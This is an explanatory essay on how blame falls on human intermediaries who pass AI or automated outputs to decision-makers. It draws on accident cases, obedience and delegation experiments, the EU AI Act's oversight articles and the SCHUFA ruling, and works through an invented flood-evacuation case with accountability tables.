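One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one important tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles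 Times blamed it "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the woman, and the car's factory emergency braking was disabled in self-driving mode. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver could face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

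Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often it applies. She also writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. The people in these cases did make real mistakes. The safety driver was looking down shortly before the crash, and police believed she had been watching a television programme. The idea is most useful as a reminder that one person's mistake can distract attention from people who had at least as much control, but it shouldn't excuse an intermediary who ignored a gauge in front of her.

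The opposite failure occurred with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could have learned of the software error only from patients who felt pain, and they mostly escaped blame. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. But so many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to decide which of them should be held responsible for the overdoses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands".

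Both failures can happen in the same case. The public may blame the planning officer while her superiors, the forecasting desk and the model's supplier blame one another.

### When blame is fair

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) explains that philosophers usually require two things before they hold someone responsible for a bad outcome. The person's actions must have contributed to the outcome (control), and the person must have understood the situation well enough (knowledge). At work, both also depend on whether the person had the authority to refuse and the time to use it, so fair blame has four conditions.

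Knowledge includes what a competent person would have found out. The planning officer can't excuse herself by saying she never looked at the river gauges if reading them was part of her job. But having the right information may not be enough if a system presents it in a way that discourages the correct response. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose until the plane stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had enough information to recover, but at the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning came back.

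The officer has more control than she might admit, because she writes the brief and decides which of the crews' reports to pass on. It is fair to hold her responsible for those two things, but not for bad drainage data that she couldn't see or for a commander who read an accurate brief and ignored it.

The weakest part of an intermediary's position is often the authority to refuse. The officer needs to be able to send a forecast back to the desk or tell the commander that she can't recommend any plan yet. If everyone expects a brief to arrive twenty minutes after each run and nobody has ever missed one, her right to refuse is mainly formal. Blaming a Duke nurse for not pressing a doctor about sepsis would mean blaming her for not using a power the hospital had barely given her.

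The officer's responsibility can change within a single night, depending on how much time she has had. If she has five minutes to write a brief, she may have no fair chance to resolve a conflict between the map and a gauge. If the conflict is still unresolved half an hour later, she may no longer have an excuse. An investigator should therefore apply the four conditions to each thing she did, instead of deciding once whether she was responsible for the evacuation.

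An organisation can ask someone to explain their part in a result even when blaming them would be unfair. The officer should be able to say why she left a gauge reading out of the brief, even if the reason is that she had no time. Her answer may be the best evidence that the deadline was too short.

### People who pass on orders

The best-known experiments on obedience show that people find it easier to take part in harm when someone else does the final act. In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The volunteers didn't know the shocks were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined data from 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, of whom 43.6 per cent continued to the maximum of 450 volts. One of the eight factors that influenced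 obedience was how indirect the relation was between the volunteer and the learner. In a version where the volunteer only helped with the procedure and another person pressed the switch, more than nine in ten volunteers continued to the end.

Kilham and Mann (1974) tested intermediaries directly in *Level of Destructive Obedience as a Function of Transmitter and Executant Roles*. Some of their Australian participants were "transmitters", who passed on the order to give a shock, and others were "executants", who pressed the button. About 54 per cent of the transmitters obeyed to the end, compared with 28 per cent of the executants. Transmitters neither decided on the shock nor delivered it, so they could tell themselves that someone else was really responsible.

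More recent experiments have used real shocks and asked people how responsible they felt. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had 36 women take turns giving orders, carrying them out and receiving mildly painful shocks. Each shock earned a small sum for the person who chose it. Participants rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose freely whether to deliver a shock, 41 per cent when someone ordered them to, and about 82 per cent when they gave the orders.

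They also used a less direct measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. People tend to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they feel that they caused the effect. Participants estimated an average delay of 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they acted under orders. Those giving the orders estimated about 477 milliseconds when they commanded a shock or its absence and 475 when they only watched someone else choose. By this measure, they felt no more agency when giving orders than when watching, so they did not gain the agency that people following orders lost.

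Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, added an intermediary role. In one condition, participants decided whether to order a shock. In another, they passed on an experimenter's order. In both studies, they rated their responsibility at about 56 per cent as intermediaries, and at 76 to 86 per cent when the decision was theirs. In the second study, people who gave orders felt more responsible when a simple robot carried them out than when another person did, perhaps because they couldn't share the responsibility with a machine. The first study found no clear difference between the two.

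The time estimates did not differ between intermediaries and people who gave their own orders. The experiment had no condition in which the participant pressed the final button, so this result doesn't show that both felt fully in control. Brain scans in the first study also showed no clear difference between the roles in how people responded to the victim's pain, but with 23 usable scans, the study could have detected only a large difference.

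Among people who chose freely, those who felt more responsible ordered fewer shocks. This is a correlation, and kinder people may feel more responsible for everything they do. Still, it gives an organisation a reason to care how responsible its intermediaries feel before anything goes wrong.

Thirteen of the 48 participants in the second study said they had deliberately disobeyed on some trials, ten of them to spare the victim. They had no official way to object, so they passed on the opposite instruction. This would be dangerous in a flood team. If the planning officer quietly changed an order she disagreed with, the commander would not know that the crews were carrying out a different plan.

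### People who hand over a decision

Delegating a decision can also protect the person at the top from punishment. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one player split money equally among four people, keep most of it for himself and a second player, or have the second player choose between those two options. One of the other two players could then pay to punish the first or second player. When the second player made the selfish choice, he received most of the punishment, although the first player had delegated the decision and gained just as much. First players delegated much more often when others could punish them, which suggests that many expected delegation to shift the punishment.

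Punishing the second player makes some sense, because he could have chosen the equal split. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, removed that option, so the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player had made an unfair choice directly. The extra punishment of the intermediary disappeared when the intermediary could only set off a random draw.

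These experiments come close to producing a moral crumple zone in a laboratory. People seem to blame someone who had some choice, even if none of the options could have led to a good result. An intermediary who picks between two bad plans because the commander has ruled out a third should record who ruled it out. But the experiments were games played for small sums of money, and an official inquiry has more time and information than an annoyed player.

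### Oversight with only one option

Faas and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when an AI system narrows their choices. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. An AI system ruled out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants had up to seven seconds to decide and could also reject all the options.

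Participants left with a single action made better decisions, because the simulated AI always kept the correct action when there was one. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. How responsible people felt did not differ significantly between those with two, four or six options. Ratings of the developer's responsibility also stayed about the same. The findings on the AI's own responsibility are less clear. The abstract reports no change in its ratings, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

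These ratings are hard to use as a guide to fair blame. In the last emergency, Faas and colleagues had arranged for every available action to crash the drone. People who had several options felt more responsible for the crash than people who had one, although they had no more power to prevent it. A planning officer may likewise feel guilty about a flood that no brief could have stopped, and an investigator shouldn't treat that guilt as evidence that she was at fault.

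The result is more useful for writing briefs. A commander who gets a single plan may approve it without feeling that the decision is hers. A second workable plan may help her feel that it is, as well as making refusal realistic. Adding a bad plan so that approving the preferred one looks like a choice would make her feel responsible without giving her more control.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

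People in the obedience experiments knew that the order would hurt someone, whereas the planning officer usually doesn't know that the order is wrong. The experiments can help explain why an officer might pass on an evacuation order despite serious doubts, but they do little to explain why she might have none. Research on automation bias is better evidence for that.

The kind of authority the participants were obeying also matters. Milgram thought they obeyed because the experimenter had the right to give orders. Critics replied that they trusted him as an expert on shocks and learning, and that this kind of trust reveals little about obedience to a commander. As Blass (1999) recounts in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, Milgram later accepted that the experimenter had been both an expert and the person in charge. Blass showed students a film of an obedient participant and asked them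 to rank six explanations, and they ranked expertise and the right to command almost equally high. The students were judging someone else's behaviour about 30 years later, so their rankings are weak evidence of what the man in the film was thinking.

In an organisation that uses AI, the authority of expertise and the authority to command can come from different places. The flood model seems to provide better information about the river than any person can, but the right to command belongs to the commander, who may know very little about the forecast. Facing both kinds of authority at once could make it harder for the intermediary to refuse than in Milgram's laboratory, although none of these experiments tested that.

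Knowing the subject matter can make refusal easier. Blass recounts how one of Milgram's participants stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks did no permanent tissue damage, he answered that he was an electrical engineer and knew what shocks do. Adam Hart also had his own knowledge to set against an expert's when he refused to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter.

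*Working Toward the Experimenter* argues that Milgram's participants identified with the experimenter and worked towards his goals, rather than simply handing him responsibility. If that is right, reminding a planning officer that she is personally responsible may not help much, because she may be passing on a doubtful order out of loyalty to the team. It would probably help more if the commander made it clear that raising well-founded objections is part of the officer's job.

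Professionals also differ from volunteers in ways that could push the results in either direction. They have training, codes of conduct, colleagues they will keep working with and careers they could lose. The rough size of the effects in these experiments therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many officers would pass on a bad order. The experiments do suggest that being an intermediary tends to weaken the feeling of responsibility, and that an organisation can't rely on conscience alone to make its intermediaries speak up.

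### How the people affected judge the arrangement

Having a human involved may reassure the people affected by a decision. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a system the city of Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes, then showed 223 people descriptions of how a city might make these decisions. Participants thought a human working with an AI system was more capable and better intentioned than an AI system alone. They also seemed to think it had more integrity, but that result came from an exploratory analysis. People who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity more highly tended to consider the process fairer.

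Neither the system's method (fixed rules or calculated probabilities) nor its data (public or private) had a clear effect of its own. Yurrita and colleagues note that earlier comparisons were inconclusive. Two studies found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and an algorithm supervised by a human, while another found that a human decision-maker advised by an algorithm could seem fairer for simple tasks.

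The participants judged a written description, so they couldn't know whether the person in it had the time or authority to change anything. This creates a temptation for organisations to appoint reviewers without power, who might improve public opinion almost as much as effective ones. Organisations should therefore tell residents in their letters what the human checked and who can change the decision, not just that a human was involved. None of the descriptions included a decision-maker who saw only an intermediary's brief, an arrangement that might well reassure people less.

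### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between an AI system's provider, which develops it or puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and the dispatch of emergency services. A general flood forecast may fall outside this category, but a system that decides which streets crews go to first may fall within it. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a system like Maven in a war.

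Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article mentions intermediaries, so an organisation has to decide whether the officer or the commander is the overseer. If it appoints the officer, she needs the authority to stop a bad forecast, not just to write a brief. If it appoints the commander, the brief has to include enough of the original output for the commander to interpret it and disagree with it.

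Article 26 also obliges a deployer to suspend a system and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. That reason will often come from field staff's reports that the system is wrong. If an intermediary doesn't pass one on, the organisation may fail in this duty without anyone at the top knowing. The duties and fines under the Act fall mainly on organisations, though an intermediary may still face discipline, a negligence claim or criminal charges under national law.

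A special rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find someone in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses of the technology.

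An intermediary's brief can easily defeat the Act's requirement that two people verify a match separately. Suppose an analyst compares two faces and writes "match confirmed", and a commander signs the brief without looking at the images. Both have approved the match, but only the analyst has verified it. If each person would wrongly confirm 30 per cent of false matches, and their errors were independent, two separate checks would let through 9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if the commander always accepted the analyst's view. The brief should therefore include both images, and the commander should record an answer before seeing the analyst's. The Act doesn't explicitly require that the second person not know the first person's answer.

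These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An organisation setting up the role now has time to test its arrangement before the law requires one.

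### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for instance when a law authorises the decision or the person has explicitly consented.

SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for details about the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The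 German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

The Court wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. This is another form of the problem of many hands, since the organisation with the authority to refuse was not the one that could explain the score.

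The judgment concerned a credit score, and courts will have to decide how far its reasoning applies to other scores. But it could also matter for intermediaries who write briefs about individuals. Suppose an employment service scores job seekers, an adviser turns each score into a one-line recommendation, and a manager nearly always signs it. If the adviser adds nothing and the manager follows the recommendation, a court could probably still find that the score was the decision, even though two people are named on the file.

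The adviser's brief to the manager should list the evidence that didn't come from the score and state what would have changed the recommendation. If the brief says only "Score 31, low chance of finding work, recommend no training", the manager has nothing but the score to rely on. "Score 31, but she finished a welding course in May that isn't in the data, so I recommend the placement" shows that the adviser was able to depart from the score and did. Advisers shouldn't write such a sentence as a formality, because it's useful only if some recommendations actually differ from what the score suggests.

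Article 22 would not normally apply to an evacuation order, which is about streets rather than personal data. Police work such as the Dutch crime predictions falls under separate EU data protection rules. Even so, any intermediary could usefully ask, as the Court did, how strongly the person who decides draws on the output, regardless of the formal division of roles.

### A wrong alert that became a wrong order

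In another invented case, floating debris jams a river gauge at the weir late on a January evening, and the gauge keeps giving a high reading. At 00:40 an engineer emails the forecasting desk to say that the gauge may be faulty. The duty forecaster marks it as faulty and wrongly assumes that the model will now stop using its readings.

At 02:10 the model raises an alert, giving an 85 per cent chance that the river will top its embankment at Station Road by 05:00. The planning officer notices that a second gauge, at the mill, has been steady since midnight. She has fifteen minutes to write a brief and leaves out the mill reading. The brief reads, "Station Road will flood by 05:00. Evacuate the sheltered flats now." The commander approves it three minutes after receiving it, without asking any questions.

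At 02:50 a crew leader radios from the embankment that the water is more than a metre below the top and not rising. He asks whether to carry on. The officer tells him the order stands and doesn't call the commander. At 03:20 an 81-year-old tenant slips on an icy step and breaks her hip. The river never rises. In the morning the desk reruns the model without the jammed gauge, and the estimated chance of flooding falls from 85 per cent to 4.

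| Person | What they knew | What they could have stopped | What they must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supplier | The model goes on using a gauge that the desk has marked as faulty | The alert, by changing the model or warning users | Whether the manual made this clear |
| Head of operations | Officers had complained that fifteen minutes was too short to check a conflict | The deadline, at any time since the complaints | Keeping the deadline, and giving crews no direct line to the commander |
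| Duty forecaster | The weir gauge might be jammed | The alert, by removing the gauge and running the model again | Assuming that the model ignored it, and not warning the officer |
| Planning officer | The mill gauge was steady and, from 02:50, the river was low | The certainty in the brief and, from 02:50, the silence towards the commander | Writing "will flood", leaving out the mill gauge and not passing on the radio call |
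| Commander | Only what was in the brief | The order, at any time before the fall | The order itself, and approving it without asking for any evidence |
| Crew leader | The river was more than a metre below the top | His own crew's work, if the rules let him pause it | Carrying on after his objection, but only if he was allowed to stop |

It is fairest to blame the officer for what she did at 02:50, when she met all four conditions. An organisation that wanted someone to blame could stop at her entry in the last column, which is the longest, but she did not meet all four when she wrote the brief at 02:25. She had little time then to find out which gauge was right and no way of knowing about the engineer's email, although adding "the mill gauge disagrees" would have taken a few seconds. When the crew leader called at 02:50, she had an eyewitness report, a telephone and half an hour before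 the accident.

The commander must answer to the public for the order because she had the authority to give it. How much blame she deserves is a separate matter. She didn't know about the mill gauge or the radio call, but she could have asked the officer what evidence pointed the other way. If she had, she would probably have learned about the gauge within seconds.

The forecaster made the first mistake, but not necessarily the most serious one. He had misunderstood a feature of the software, and whether that was careless depends on what the supplier and his managers had told him. If the manual didn't explain the feature, they bear most of the responsibility for his misunderstanding. The harm would probably not have happened if any one of several people in the table had acted differently, which is a reason to fill in every row rather than to excuse everyone.

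### The records behind the table

The investigator could not have filled in the table from interviews alone. After a bad night, people remember their own part generously, and even professional pilots have sincerely remembered warning signs that weren't there. Four records would provide most of what the investigator needs:

| Record | Entry for that night | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Original output, with the readings behind it | 02:10: 85 per cent by 05:00. Weir gauge high, marked faulty at 00:44, still in use | The error started before the officer saw anything |
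| Officer's changes | 02:25: "85 per cent" became "will flood". Mill gauge left out | The brief was more certain than the model |
| Approval | 02:28: commander opened the brief on her phone, not the map. No questions | What she had in front of her when she gave the order |
| Objections | 02:50: crew leader reported low water. Officer replied that the order stands. No call to the commander | Who objected, who heard it and where it stopped |

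Without the original output, the officer could not prove that the model had given 85 per cent, and people might suspect her of inventing the danger. Without the brief as the officer sent it, the commander could not show that she never saw the mill gauge. If nobody had logged the radio call, the crew leader would seem to have watched an empty embankment and said nothing.

The AI Act will require only part of this. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the system must also log who verified each match. Neither duty covers the officer's draft, the crew's objection or the commander's reasons. Six months may also be too short, since a claim for a broken hip can arrive later than that. The organisation should ask a lawyer how late such claims can arrive and keep all four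 records together for at least that long.

An officer working at half past two in the morning won't fill in a long form. Software can automatically save the output, the brief and the time of approval, and mark the differences between the output and the brief. Many emergency services already record radio calls. The officer then only has to type a line on why she left something out or changed it. "No time to check mill gauge" would be enough, and the commander would have known from it what information was missing.

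People may write less if they expect the record to be used against them, much as some of Duke's doctors reportedly feared that a sepsis warning would help a lawsuit. An organisation can promise not to discipline anyone for recording an honest doubt, though it can't promise that a court will never see its logs. It can also have someone outside the chain hold the records so that nobody edits them afterwards.

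The table is also worth filling in before anything goes wrong. After an exercise, the team can go through one wrong forecast and write down who knew what and who could have stopped it. If the officer has to answer for something she had no power to stop, the team should give her that power or move the responsibility to someone who has it. If nobody has to answer for a mistake, the head of operations should put a name beside it before the next storm.
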